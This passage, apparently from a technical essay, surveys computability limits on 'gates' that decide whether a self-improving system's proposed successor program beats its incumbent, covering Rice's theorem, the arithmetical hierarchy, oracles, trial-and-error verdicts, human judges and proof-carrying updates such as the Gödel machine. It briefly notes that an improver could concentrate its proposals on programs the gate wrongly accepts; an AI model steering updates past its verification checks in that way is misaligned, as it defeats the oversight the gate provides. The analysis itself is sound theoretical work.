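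In the running example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0. Almost all of these machines never halt, so they are no better than an incumbent that scores 0, and a gate that rejects everything would be right about them. But it would never accept an improvement, so a gate can be highly accurate on randomly chosen programs and still be useless for self-improvement.

The result also depends on details of the model that usually make no difference. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that their argument fails for machines whose tape is infinite in both directions, because the head cannot fall off the end. For those machines, they show only that halting is decidable for about 13.5%, the share with no instruction that leads to the halt state. They compare this to counting C++ programs with syntax errors as programs that do nothing, which would make almost every program trivial.

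Later work confirms that the choice of model matters. A universal function can simulate every other computable function. Calude and Desfontaines, in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, proved that halting is decidable for almost all inputs to infinitely many universal functions, but not for infinitely many others. Bienvenu and colleagues (2015) observe that the universal machine corresponding to Hamkins and Miasnikov's model is not *optimal*. An optimal machine's programs are at most a fixed number of bits longer than those of any other machine. It follows that no algorithm can decide halting for almost all programs on an optimal machine.

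None of these results measures how often a gate would err on a real improver's proposals. Useful programs make up a negligible share of all programs, so a method can fail on every useful program and still be right about almost all programs. An improver also does not choose its proposals uniformly at random. It could favor code that is easy to verify, which would make hard cases rarer than they are among useful programs. But if it generates many candidates and keeps submitting variants of those that come closest to passing, it may concentrate on programs that the gate wrongly accepts.

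## How the difficulty depends on what "better" means

If a semantic score ranks some program above another, no gate for that score is both sound and complete, but some of these scores are harder to judge than others. In the running example, a procedure can confirm every case in which a candidate beats an incumbent that outputs 0. If "better" instead means succeeding on every input where the incumbent succeeds, no procedure can confirm every case in which the candidate is better, however long it runs, and none can confirm every case in which it isn't.

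### Counting quantifiers

Logicians classify such questions by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate in their statements. "Program m halts on input x" means that there exists a number s such that m halts on x within s steps. The condition after "such that" is decidable. Questions with a single "there exists" in front of a decidable condition form the class Σ₁. They are exactly the semi-decidable questions, since a procedure can try s = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the condition holds. "Program m never halts on x" means that for all s, m has not halted on x within s steps, so it belongs to the class Π₁, which contains the negations of the questions in Σ₁.

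"Program m is total" means that for all x, there exists an s such that m halts on x within s steps, so it needs both quantifiers. It belongs to Π₂, the class of questions that start with "for all" and switch once to "there exists". Questions in Σ₂, which Wiedermann proposed as a bound on human-level intelligence, start with "there exists" and switch once to "for all". The classes continue upwards without end and form the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed in the 1940s. Kleene proved that every level contains questions that belong to no lower level, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

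Hofstra's *Recursion Theory* (2007) classifies a question by counting how often its quantifiers alternate between "for all" and "there exists". To count the alternations, one first writes the question with decidable conditions, quantifiers and the words "and", "or" and "not", then moves all the quantifiers to the front. Neighboring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can encode a pair of numbers. A quantifier with a limit, such as "for all x below 100", does not count, because a procedure can check the cases one by one.

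The recipe gives only an upper bound, since another wording of the question might need fewer alternations. We can show that no wording needs fewer by proving that the question is *complete* for its class, meaning that a mechanical procedure can translate every question in the class into this one. Halting is complete for Σ₁ and totality is complete for Π₂.

The table classifies several meanings of "q is better than p". A program *succeeds* on an input if it halts there with a correct output. We assume that a procedure can check whether an output is correct. The last column shows which answers a procedure can always confirm if it can run as long as it needs.

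| Meaning of "better" | Programs | Quantifiers | Class | Confirmable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q succeeds on one given input, where we know that p fails | all | there exists | Σ₁ | yes |
| q succeeds on one given input and p fails on it | all | there exists; and for all | Δ₂ | neither |
| q succeeds wherever p does | all | for all, there exists | Π₂ | neither |
| q succeeds wherever p does | total | for all | Π₁ | no |
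| q has a higher weighted average | all | there exists, for all | Σ₂ | neither |
| q has a higher weighted average | total | there exists | Σ₁ | yes |
| q has a higher weighted average, with a promised minimum gap | total | none without a limit | decidable | both |
| q gives every output that p gives, at least as fast | all | for all | Π₁ | no |

### Success on one input

The first row is the running example, with an incumbent that we know scores 0. A candidate is better if there exists an s such that it outputs 1 on input 0 within s steps. A search can therefore find improvements if it has no deadline. It must not finish with one proposal before it starts the next, because it would get stuck on the first proposal that loops. Instead it interleaves them:

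```
search, on incumbent p and proposer E:
    for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        for i = 0 to n - 1:
            run proposal E(p, i) on input 0 for n steps
            if it has output 1: return it
```

Suppose E(p, 0) loops, E(p, 1) outputs 7, and E(p, 2) outputs 1 after five steps. The search returns an improvement by round 5, after at most 45 simulated steps. In general, if proposal i outputs 1 after s steps, the search finds it by round i + 1 or round s, whichever is later. If the search continues after each success, it eventually finds every improvement on the list.

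This is consistent with the proof by Moser and colleagues that no searcher is both sound and weakly complete, because a searcher must always halt, and the interleaved search does not. If the list contains no improvement, the search runs forever without answering "none", and someone waiting for it cannot tell whether an improvement is about to appear.

The proposer that defeats every searcher does not defeat this search. That proposer lists one candidate, q, followed by copies of the incumbent, and q runs the search and outputs 0 if the search returns q. The search returns a program only after that program has output 1. It cannot return q, which would then output 0, or the incumbent, which also outputs 0. The search therefore runs forever, and so does q, because q needs the search's result before it can output anything. Since q then scores 0, the list contains no improvement for the search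 to miss.

The second row drops the assumption that we know the incumbent's score. Now q is better if there exists an s such that q outputs 1 within s steps, and for all t, p has not output 1 within t steps. We can move either quantifier to the front, so the question belongs to both Σ₂ and Π₂, which means it belongs to Δ₂. A procedure that may revise its verdict needs to change it at most twice, but no procedure can confirm every true case. If q just outputs 1, confirming that q is better means confirming that p never outputs 1, which may require confirming that p runs forever. No procedure can confirm every false case either, because p may output 0 while q runs forever.

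The extra difficulty comes entirely from incumbents that do not halt. If p halts on input 0, we can run it to learn its score, and the problem is then the case in the first row.

### Keeping every success

An engineer may want a guarantee that an update breaks nothing, meaning that q succeeds on every input where p succeeds. Formally, for all inputs x and all s, if p succeeds on x within s steps, there exists a t such that q succeeds on x within t steps. This puts the question in Π₂.

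It is also complete for Π₂, by an argument that Hofstra uses for totality. Take any statement of the form "for all x, there exists a y such that R(x, y)", where R is decidable. Let 1 be the correct output on every input, and let p always output 1. Let q, on input x, try y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until R(x, y) holds, then output 1. The program q keeps every success of p exactly when the statement is true.

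In general, no procedure can confirm either answer. To confirm a "yes", a procedure would have to check infinitely many inputs. To confirm a "no", it might have to establish that q runs forever on some input, which no finite run can show.

If q must also succeed somewhere that p fails, there must exist an input x and a number t such that q succeeds on x within t steps and, for all s, p has not succeeded on x within s steps. This second condition is in Σ₂, and the combined question is in neither Σ₂ nor Π₂. A designer can avoid the extra difficulty by naming an input on which p is sure to fail and requiring q to succeed there. The second condition is then only semi-decidable, and the whole question stays in Π₂.

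The question becomes easier if both programs are total. We can then run p and q on any input, wait for both to halt and check their outputs. If there is a regression, meaning an input where p succeeds and q fails, testing inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find one. The absence of regressions is therefore a Π₁ property.

But no procedure can confirm the absence of regressions in every case where there are none. Consider again the total program that outputs 0 on input n if m halts on x within n steps, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the correct output is always 1, and this program is the candidate to replace an incumbent that always outputs 1. The candidate then has a regression exactly when m halts on x. A procedure that could always confirm the absence of regressions in total programs could therefore confirm that m runs forever on x whenever it does, which no procedure can do for every m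 and x. We also can't compute in advance how many tests would be enough, because that would make halting decidable.

### A weighted average

Most designers would accept a few regressions in exchange for enough new successes. One way to express this is to give input 0 a weight of 1/2, input 1 a weight of 1/4, input 2 a weight of 1/8, and so on, so that the weights add up to 1. A program's score is the total weight of the inputs on which it succeeds. Suppose again that both programs are total.

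After testing the first n inputs on both programs, we know their scores apart from the contribution of the untested inputs, which have a total weight of 1/2ⁿ. Let the measured gap be the weight that q has won so far minus the weight that p has won. The true gap can differ from this by at most 1/2ⁿ. If the measured gap exceeds the untested weight, q is certain to be better. For example:

| Input | Weight | p | q | Measured gap | Untested weight |
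|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | succeeds | succeeds | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | fails | succeeds | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | succeeds | fails | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/16 | succeeds | succeeds | 1/8 | 1/16 |

After input 3, q is ahead by 1/8 with 1/16 left to test. Even if p succeeds and q fails on every remaining input, q still wins by 1/16, so we can accept it. Input 2 is a regression, so q fails the stricter test of keeping every success.

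This method eventually detects any positive gap, because the untested weight shrinks towards zero. Once that weight is less than half the true gap, the measured gap must exceed it. For total programs, "q has a higher average than p" is therefore semi-decidable, and so is "q has a lower average than p", by the same argument with p and q swapped.

If the scores are tied, however, testing may never confirm it. Suppose that, in the example, p succeeds and q fails on input 3 and on every later input. The measured gap is then 1/16 after input 3, 1/32 after input 4, and so on, always equal to the untested weight. The scores are equal, but after any number of tests q could still turn out to be better.

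No procedure can decide every case. Let p be the total program that outputs 1 until m halts on x and 0 from then on, and let q always output 1, which is again the correct output. If m never halts on x, p and q score the same, and if it halts after k steps, q scores 1/2ᵏ higher. A procedure that could always tell whether q is better would therefore solve the halting problem.

A promised minimum gap removes the problem. Suppose we know that q is either better by at least 0.01 or not better at all. Eight tests are enough, since they leave an untested weight of 1/256, or about 0.004. The measured gap is then at least 0.006 if q is better and at most 0.004 if it is not. For any promised gap δ, we need enough tests to bring the untested weight below δ/2. Drawing inputs at random can also reveal a gap, with some probability of error.

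The rule is still sound if the promise is false, because it accepts q only when the measured gap exceeds the untested weight, which guarantees that q is better. It may miss an improvement, but only one smaller than 0.01. Moser and colleagues suggest a similar one-sided rule for scores that a program can approximate but not compare exactly. Under their rule, the program accepts only when the approximation certifies a gap of at least a known margin.

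Weights that fall this quickly give later inputs little influence. Input 20 has a weight of about one in two million, so a promised gap of 0.01 does not rule out a regression on that input. Weights that fall more slowly would make later inputs count for more, but the procedure would need more tests. The procedure works for any computable weights with a known finite total.

The procedure also depends on both programs being total. If one of them loops on an input the procedure tests, the procedure never answers, so it is not a gate. For example, it never answers on its own diagonal candidate, because each needs the other's output before it can finish. The candidate is therefore not total, so it is not a counterexample to the procedure, which is meant to judge only pairs of total programs.

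For programs that may loop forever, averages are harder. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) classifies questions about the expected outcome of programs that make random choices, which include a program run on a randomly chosen input. It proves that deciding whether an expected outcome exceeds a given number is Σ₁-complete, deciding whether it is below a given number is Σ₂-complete, and deciding whether it equals a given fraction is Π₂-complete. The first two differ because a finite number of runs can show that a score is above, say, 0.6, but a score that looks lower may still rise when slow runs finish.

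Program q scores higher than program p exactly when there is a fraction r such that q scores more than r and p scores at most r. The condition on q needs another "there exists" and the condition on p needs a "for all", so the question is in Σ₂. As with success on one input, the extra difficulty comes from the incumbent, p. If we know that p scores exactly 0.6, a procedure can confirm that q scores more whenever it does. A promised minimum gap between the scores does not make the comparison decidable here, because success on input 0 alone is worth 1/2, and whether a program succeeds on that input is undecidable.

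### Speed and size

Rice's theorem does not directly apply to scores that measure speed or length, because they are not semantic. Some of these scores are easy to judge. If "better" means shorter, a gate that compares the lengths of the two programs is sound and complete. If "better" means faster on one input where p halts, we can run p, count its steps and check whether q halts in fewer.

A speed requirement can even make a question easier. Suppose that whenever p halts on an input x in s steps, q must halt on x within s steps with the same output. We can check each pair of x and s by running both programs for s steps, so the question is in Π₁. Without the speed requirement, q could take any amount of time, and the question would be in Π₂.

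Designers often care more about how running time grows with the input than about exact step counts. *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) extends Rice's theorem to any property that two programs always share if they compute the same function and their running times grow at similar rates. If such a property is decidable, either all programs have it or none do. If it is semi-decidable, it depends only on the function and not on the running time. No procedure can therefore decide whether a program runs in polynomial time (that is, whether its running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length), or even confirm this in every case where it is true.

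The diagonal candidate shows why the limit on gates extends to such scores. It runs the gate on p and its own code, which takes the same number of steps whatever the candidate's input is. If the gate rejects it, the candidate then behaves like the better program hi with a fixed delay. If the score ignores fixed delays, the gate has still rejected an improvement.

Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, from the 1960s, shows that some functions have no fastest program. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, surveys the theorem and later work on it. Write T_i(x) for the number of steps that program i takes on input x, and choose any computable function R, however fast it grows. Then there is a total computable function f such that, for every program i that computes f, another program j also computes f and

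R(T_j(x)) ≤ T_i(x) for all but finitely many x.

For example, if R(t) is 2ᵗ and program i takes a million steps on an input, program j takes at most 19, with finitely many exceptions. The theorem also applies to program j, which gives a still faster program, and so on forever. This is possible because the exceptions can change at each stage, so the running time on any particular input does not have to keep falling. Asperti notes in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework* that computational problems therefore do not, in general, have an inherent complexity.

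The proof constructs f so that no fast program computes it. It numbers all programs and gives each one a time allowance that grows rapidly with the input and is much larger for programs early in the list. Computing f(x) involves running programs 0 to x on input x within their allowances. The value of f(x) is chosen to differ from the output of every program that finishes within its allowance for the first time. None of those programs computes f, so they can be ignored on later inputs. Any program that does compute f must exceed its allowance on all but finitely many inputs.

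Most of the work in computing f goes into checking programs early in the list, because their allowances are largest. But f rules out each program at most once, so after some point it rules out no more of the first u programs. A faster program can store the values of f up to that point and skip those u programs afterwards. A larger u makes the program faster still.

We cannot compute how many values the faster program should store, because some of the first u programs never finish in time and no general procedure can identify them. We could instead store only how many of the first u programs f ever rules out. This number is between 0 and u, so there are u + 1 candidate programs, all about equally fast. One of them computes f, and each of the others gives a wrong output on at most u inputs. An improver can therefore have a finite list that is certain to contain a faster correct program but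 no general way to identify it.

Blum proved in 1971 that this obstacle is unavoidable when the speedup is large enough, because no procedure can turn every program for such a function f into a faster one that also computes f. But if the faster program may be wrong on finitely many inputs, a procedure can find large speedups for any function whose programs all have them.

The functions in these proofs are artificial, and a speedup that begins only at enormous inputs has no practical value. Van Emde Boas reports a result by Claus-Peter Schnorr that makes this objection more precise. For large speedups, no computable bound can limit both the length of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it fails to deliver the speedup. The theorem rules out a perfect program optimizer, but compiler writers can still improve particular programs.

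## What outside data, teachers and experience can change

Besides code, a gate can use test data, measurements, other models and people, and it can revise its verdict as a successor's record grows. Some limits on self-improvement exist only because a system lacks information, and they disappear once it gets that information. The limit on gates has a different source, since a gate already has the complete code of both programs.

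### Limits that come from missing information

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, Zenil (2026) studies a language model that trains repeatedly on its own output. In each round, a share α of the training data comes from outside and the rest from the model. Outside data include text written by people, feedback from an environment, simulator results and outputs that an external verifier has checked.

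With no outside data, the model deteriorates in two ways. A finite sample of its output misses some rare outputs, so the next model assigns them almost no probability, and variety shrinks from round to round. Random errors also accumulate. Suppose each round adds an independent error with variance σ² to the model's average output. Outside data pull the average back towards the truth, and if they make up a constant share α of each round's training data, the variance of the average settles at σ²/(2α − α²). This is about 5σ² when α is 10% and about 50σ² when α is 1%. As α approaches zero, the variance grows without limit, so the average can drift arbitrarily far from the truth.

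Zenil proves collapse only when α, the share of outside data, shrinks towards zero. If α stays above some positive level and the model can represent any distribution exactly, training converges to the true distribution. If α is fixed at 10%, each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so 22 rounds remove about 90% of it.

Zenil argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement assume that α approaches zero, because they describe systems that need less and less human input. But a system without human input can still receive outside data in Zenil's sense, for example by running its successors on real tasks. Zenil replies that open-ended work has no perfect verifier, and that a trained model used as a verifier can collapse in the same way.

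An argument that has circulated online concludes that no program can write a more intelligent successor. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. If a program p writes a program q without reading any input, the complexity of q can exceed that of p by at most a fixed constant, because "run p" describes q.

This conclusion also depends on the false premise that a better program is more complex. A table of predictions with a thousand random errors is more complex than the short formula that gives the correct predictions. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a program that practices chess for a day has almost the same complexity as one that practices for a century.

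The argument shows that a program cannot deduce a fact that is independent of everything it has, such as the result of a coin toss in another room. But the program can receive that fact in a message. After reading the results of 1,000 tosses, it can write a successor that contains them, which can be about 1,000 bits more complex than the original program.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives the exact condition under which missing information makes a yes-or-no task impossible. A rule that always answers correctly from what it observes exists if and only if no two situations produce the same observation but require different answers.

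A gate is given the text of p and q. If the score J is a fixed function of programs, that text determines whether J(q) > J(p). The correct verdict is therefore a mathematical function of the text, but no procedure computes it. Since the text already contains all the necessary information, outside data could only supply the results of computations that no gate can perform in general.

Sometimes the definition of J is incomplete, for instance because nobody knows which tasks users will bring. Data can fill this gap, but the theorem holds even when the definition is complete, as in the running example.

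### Finite data

A dataset is a finite string, so it can be written into the gate's code. The result is still an ordinary gate, with a diagonal candidate that contains a copy of the dataset. Lu proves more generally that a fixed finite string cannot make an undecidable question decidable, however the string was obtained. This result also covers the stored parameters of a trained model, since they are a fixed finite string.

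Letting the gate rewrite itself does not help either. Lu shows that one fixed program can simulate a system that revises its solver, its evaluator and the procedure that makes the revisions, as long as each step is computable.

Finite data can still extend the range in which a gate is right. Consider all programs of at most 100 bits, and let h be the number of them that halt on input 0. h fits in 101 bits. A gate that stores h can run all these programs in parallel until h of them have halted. The others will never halt, so the gate then has every output these programs produce on input 0. In the running example, it can judge every pair of these programs correctly. If it rejects all longer candidates, it always halts.

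No computable function of the size limit bounds how long such a gate has to wait. The number h is also hard to obtain, because running the programs can confirm that at least h of them halt but can't rule out that more will. If the stored number is too large, the gate waits forever, and if it is too small, the gate may stop before a slow program has produced its output.

The stored number also doesn't help the gate judge longer programs. For an incumbent in the group, the gate's diagonal candidate must be longer than 100 bits, because the gate correctly judges every candidate up to that length. A list of the right numbers for all size limits would cover every program, but that list is infinite and uncomputable.

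### A source that candidates can also consult

In 1939, Turing introduced a way to study programs that get unlimited outside help. Such a program can consult an *oracle*, a fixed and possibly infinite table of answers, by sending it a number and receiving the entry at that position. The table can represent a database or a measuring instrument. If the answers depend on earlier events, each question can include the relevant history.

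Let A be any oracle that both the gate and the candidates can query. J(q) is now 1 if q outputs 1 on input 0 while connected to A, and 0 otherwise. Let V be a gate that always halts when connected to A, and let p output 0. The diagonal candidate q is the same as before, except that it sends V's queries to A when it runs V on p and itself.

GetSelf still works because the recursion theorem only rearranges program text, and an instruction that queries A is also program text. Since the table is fixed, V receives the same answers inside q as outside, so it returns the same verdict. As before, q outputs 0 if V accepts it and 1 if V rejects it, so V is wrong about q either way.

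The proof *relativizes*, meaning that every step remains valid when all the programs can consult A, however informative A is. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts on any input. A program with this oracle can decide halting for all ordinary programs, but none can decide it for all programs that have the oracle.

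The proof requires A to give candidates the same answers it gives the gate. Otherwise, the copy of V inside q might return a different verdict from the real V, and q might no longer be a counterexample.

### A source that only the gate can consult

Suppose instead that the gate can consult A and the candidates cannot. If some program computes A's answers, the restriction makes no difference in principle, because the diagonal candidate can contain that program and run it whenever V queries A.

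A teacher that is itself a program therefore cannot make a gate both sound and complete. Lu applies this reasoning to language models. A model with fixed parameters, a fixed rule for choosing each word and a time limit on every query computes an ordinary function, and its mistakes are part of that function. Consulting the model may greatly reduce the computation a gate needs, but it does not add to the questions that programs can decide.

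Avoiding undecidability in every case requires an oracle that no program can compute. In the running example, a halting oracle is enough. The gate writes a program that runs q on input 0 and halts only if the output is 1, then queries the oracle on whether that program halts. It does the same for p, and accepts if the program for q halts and the one for p does not. This gate is sound and complete for ordinary programs, because none of them can reproduce its verdicts in every case.

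A halting oracle is not enough for every meaning of "better". According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, it makes exactly the Δ₂ questions decidable. When programs may loop, the question of whether q succeeds wherever p does is Π₂-complete, so it remains undecidable even for a gate with this oracle.

Not every uncomputable oracle is useful either. A sound and complete gate for the running example would solve the halting problem, so the outside source it uses must provide at least as much information as a halting oracle.

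Such information could come from very simple teachers. Lu describes an infinite row of them, each of whom either always answers yes or always answers no. A program can imitate any one of them, but the list of which teachers answer yes may be uncomputable. A program that can consult all the teachers has access to that list.

Nobody could recognize such a source from its answers alone, because any finite set of yes-or-no answers fits both a computable table and an uncomputable one. Lu constructs the computable table by filling in every other entry with "no", and the uncomputable one by filling them in with the halting oracle's answers. Choosing between the tables would require an argument about how the source works.

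### Coin flips

Moser and colleagues prove that random choices do not help a gate whose probability of error is at most one third on every pair of programs. Suppose that such a gate flips fair coins and halts whatever the outcomes are. A program without coins can then work out the right verdict on p and q:

1. Follow both outcomes of every coin flip. The possible runs form a branching tree.
2. Run every branch to its end. This takes a finite time because the tree is finite. In an infinite tree, one outcome of the first flip would have infinitely many branches beyond it, then one outcome of the second flip, and so on. Following these outcomes would give a run that never halts.
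3. Add the probabilities of the branches that accept. If the gate flips three coins and accepts on six of the eight outcomes, the total is 3/4.
4. Accept if the total is at least 1/2, and reject otherwise.

The total is at least 2/3 if q is better and at most 1/3 if it is not, so this program is always right. It would then be a sound and complete gate that uses no coins, and no such gate can exist.

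The same conclusion holds if the gate halts only with probability one, for example because it flips a coin until it gets heads. The tree may then be infinite, but a program can explore it level by level until branches with a total probability above 1/2 agree on a verdict. Only the right verdict can pass 1/2, and it eventually does. Moser and colleagues trace this extension to a 1956 paper by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro.

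The bound on errors is essential, because a gate that decides by coin flip is right about each pair with probability 1/2 but is useless. The bound also has to hold for each pair separately, so the result does not exclude a gate that is usually right about the pairs it receives.

The 1956 result holds even though a machine that reads an endless series of fair coin flips almost certainly receives uncomputable input. Phillips raises this apparent paradox as an objection in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides about the paper. But a reliable gate must reach the same correct verdict on most sequences of flips, so a program can find that verdict by simulating the gate on possible flips, even though it cannot compute any typical sequence.

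De Leeuw and colleagues proved that a machine with a biased coin can list sets that no ordinary machine can list, if the coin's probability of heads is an uncomputable number. By flipping the coin more and more times, the machine can estimate the binary digits of that probability one after another, and those digits could encode the answers to halting questions. Such a coin is an uncomputable oracle in another form, and a physical one would have to keep exactly the same bias forever.

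### Verdicts that may change

A reviewer who gains more experience with a program can correct an earlier verdict. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's*, Putnam (1961) asks what becomes decidable if a procedure may change its answer finitely many times and need not signal that it has finished. Putnam compares this to "Humean induction", after David Hume's account of reasoning from past cases to future ones. Someone who always bets on the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes, but can never be sure that no more will follow.

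Dartmouth's *The Limit Lemma* (2022) gives the modern definition of a *limit-computable* function. A function f is limit-computable if there is a computable function g(n, s), the guess at f(n) at stage s, that for each n changes only finitely often as s grows and then stays at f(n).

In the running example, at stage s we can run p and q on input 0 for s steps and guess "accept" if q has output 1 and p has not, and "reject" otherwise. Suppose q outputs 1 after 40 steps and p does so after 900. The guess is "reject" through stage 39, "accept" from stage 40 through stage 899, and "reject" from stage 900 on.

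No pair requires more than two changes of answer. Putnam proved that the number of changes can be capped in advance exactly for questions built from semi-decidable ones with "and", "or" and "not". The question of whether q outputs 1 and p does not is built this way.

The diagonal construction does not defeat this procedure. Suppose q runs the procedure for 1,000 stages and then does the opposite of what the latest guess implies. The procedure eventually reaches the stage at which q produces its output, and it then corrects its guess. If q instead waits for the final guess, it waits forever and outputs nothing, because nothing marks a guess as final. It therefore scores 0, and "reject" is correct.

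According to the *limit lemma*, a question is limit-computable if and only if a program with a halting oracle can decide it. The proof has two directions:

- *From guesses to the oracle.* For s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, ask the oracle whether a search for a change of guess after stage s would ever halt. The first time the oracle says no, the guess at stage s is final.
- *From the oracle to guesses.* At stage s, run the oracle program for s steps. Whenever it asks whether some program halts, run that program for s steps and answer yes only if it has halted. The real run of the oracle program asks finitely many questions. Once s is large enough, all these answers are right and the run finishes, so the guess is right from then on.

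Running programs for longer and longer can therefore replace a halting oracle, except that no general method can determine when the answer has become final. If a procedure could always find a stage at which the guess was right, reading the guess at that stage would decide the question. Lu proves that even if every guess changes at most once, no procedure can always find a stage after which it will stay the same. The rule "stop when the verdict has not changed for 1,000 stages" turns the guesses into an ordinary gate, which has its own diagonal candidate.

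Installing an update and restoring the old version when something breaks works this way. Suppose both versions halt on every input, people can check their outputs, and the system eventually tries every input. If the new version fails on an input that the old one handled correctly, the system will discover this and restore the old version. It changes its verdict at most once, but only after the failure has occurred.

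Even revisable verdicts cannot settle every question. If programs may loop, the question of whether q succeeds wherever p does is outside Δ₂, so it is not limit-computable.

### When finitely many answers are enough

Data can settle a question about infinitely many inputs if the possible answers are restricted enough in advance. Lu studies when a learner can do without a teacher. The learner asks the teacher about a hidden rule, and the teacher always answers correctly, with 1 for yes or 0 for no.

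In Lu's example, the rule depends only on the last three binary digits of a whole number, labelled c, b and a from left to right. The rule adds up a fixed selection of these digits and outputs 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. There are eight possible selections, including the empty one, which give a family of eight rules. The learner has this description of the family but not the selection the rule uses.

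Suppose the hidden rule uses a and b, and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6. The replies are 0, 1 and 1. The rule that uses only c would have produced the same three replies, but the two rules disagree about the number 1:

| Input | Digits c, b, a | Rule using a and b | Rule using only c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

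The question about 6 gave the learner no new information, because the learner could have worked out the reply from the replies about 3 and 5. Each binary digit of 6 is the sum of the matching digits of 3 and 5, if 1 + 1 counts as 0, so for every rule in the family, the reply about 6 is the sum of the other two replies.

If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 1, the replies are 0, 1 and 1. In the number 1, only the digit a is 1, so the last reply shows that the rule uses a. The reply of 0 for 3 then shows that it also uses b, and the reply of 1 for 5 shows that it does not use c. After these three replies, the learner knows the rule and can answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

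Lu proves the general result for rules that add up a selection of d binary features of the input. Past replies determine the answer for a new input exactly when its features are a sum of the features of inputs already asked about. If r is the smallest number of inputs whose features generate every feature pattern that occurs, then r questions suffice. No deterministic learner can guarantee success with fewer, because k yes-or-no replies distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules and there are 2ʳ different rules.

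The learner may rewrite the program that chooses its questions. In Lu's method, a fixed guard runs this program for a limited time and uses its question only if earlier replies do not already determine the answer. Otherwise, the guard uses a question from a list supplied in advance. Every reply therefore eliminates some of the remaining rules, and the learner finishes within r questions however it rewrites the program.

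The method extends to any finite list of N total programs, one of which computes the teacher's rule. It needs a finite set of test inputs and a guarantee that if two programs on the list agree on all the tests, they agree on every input. While the remaining programs disagree on some test, the learner asks the teacher about that test, and the reply eliminates at least one program, so the learner needs at most N − 1 questions.

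These guarantees cover a rule, not arbitrary code meant to follow it. After the three replies, the learner installs a fixed program with the selection filled in. A gate could safely accept successors written in this format, but by Rice's theorem, no gate can decide whether an arbitrary program gives the rule's answer on every input.

The method also depends on a correct description of the family. In the three-digit example, the description is part of the definition, but no general procedure can extract one from arbitrary code. For any program m and input x, let g be the program that outputs 1 on input n if m halts on x within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Let z be the program that always outputs 0. Both programs are total and form a family of two.

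If m never halts on x, then g and z compute the same function, and any set of tests is adequate, even an empty one. If m halts after k steps, then g and z differ on every input from k upwards, so an adequate set of tests must include one of these inputs. If a procedure could produce a finite adequate set for every such family, we could run g on those tests and look for an output of 1. We would find one exactly when m halts on x, so the procedure would solve the halting problem.

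A teacher's replies do not remove this obstacle. After the teacher replies 0 on every input from 0 to 999,999, g and z may be the same function or may first differ on a later input. A halting oracle or a proof about these particular programs could settle this. If all the programs on a list are guaranteed to compute different functions, an ordinary search is enough, because it eventually finds an input on which any two of them disagree. Lu also tests rules for ending the questions when the estimated error is low. These rules need no complete description of the family, but they do not guarantee the right answer on every input.

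### Human judgment

The impossibility theorems do not cover gates that consult people, which Moser and colleagues see as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the theorems do not show that people can judge programs better than machines can.

If some program could compute a person's replies, even a program nobody will ever write, then a gate that consults this person gives the same verdicts as some ordinary gate, and the impossibility theorem applies. The diagonal candidate would exist, but it would have to simulate the person, so nobody might be able to write it in practice.

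People also give different answers to the same question at different times. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models human judgment as a random source. Each question has a fixed probability of a yes answer, and every reply is independent, even when someone repeats the question. If a program could compute these probabilities, it could simulate the possible replies just as it simulates coin flips, so no gate that always halts could keep its probability of error at or below one third on every pair, even with a person's help.

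The remaining possibility is that human judgment is not computable. A sound and complete gate for the running example would then need the person's replies to carry as much information as a halting oracle. The theorems do not rule this out, but no record of correct verdicts could establish it, because a person judges only finitely many programs and a finite table can reproduce all those verdicts. The long failure to settle Goldbach's conjecture is evidence against it, since settling the conjecture only requires deciding whether one short program halts.

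People may still be needed to supply information about the goal. Lu gives the example of a person who privately chooses 0 or 1 and wants a program to output that number. If nothing else reveals the choice, no program is guaranteed to succeed without a message from this person, however much computing power it has. One truthful message is enough for the program to output the right number forever. A designer can similarly tell a gate what J should reward, but the gate still has to determine which candidates score higher.

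## Accepting only successors that come with a proof

A gate that cannot be both sound and complete can still be sound and accept many improvements. One way is to make the proposer do the difficult work of proving that a candidate q is better than p. The proposer submits the proof with q, and the gate only checks the proof. Moser and colleagues call this design "proof-carrying updates".

In formal logic, a proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check the list line by line, and the check always ends. The gate accepts q if every line is valid and the last line is "J(q) > J(p)", and it rejects q otherwise. The gate has to write this last statement itself from the code of p and q, because a proposer who could choose it might prove something easier that only looks similar.

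A person, a search program or even an untrusted AI system can supply the proof, because an invalid proof fails the check.

The gate is sound if its axioms are true, but consistency alone is not enough. For example, the standard axioms of arithmetic remain consistent if we add the false axiom that they lead to a contradiction, because they cannot prove their own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). With the added axiom, we can prove that a search for a contradiction in the standard axioms eventually halts. A candidate that runs this search and then outputs 1 would therefore pass the gate, although it actually runs forever and scores 0.

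### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a complete self-improving system designed around this idea. Its initial software, p, has two parts that share the computer's time. One interacts with the environment and can use any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for provably useful changes to p, including changes to itself.

The machine's goal is a formal utility function u. In the standard version, u is the expected sum of all rewards from the present time t to the end of the machine's life at time T:

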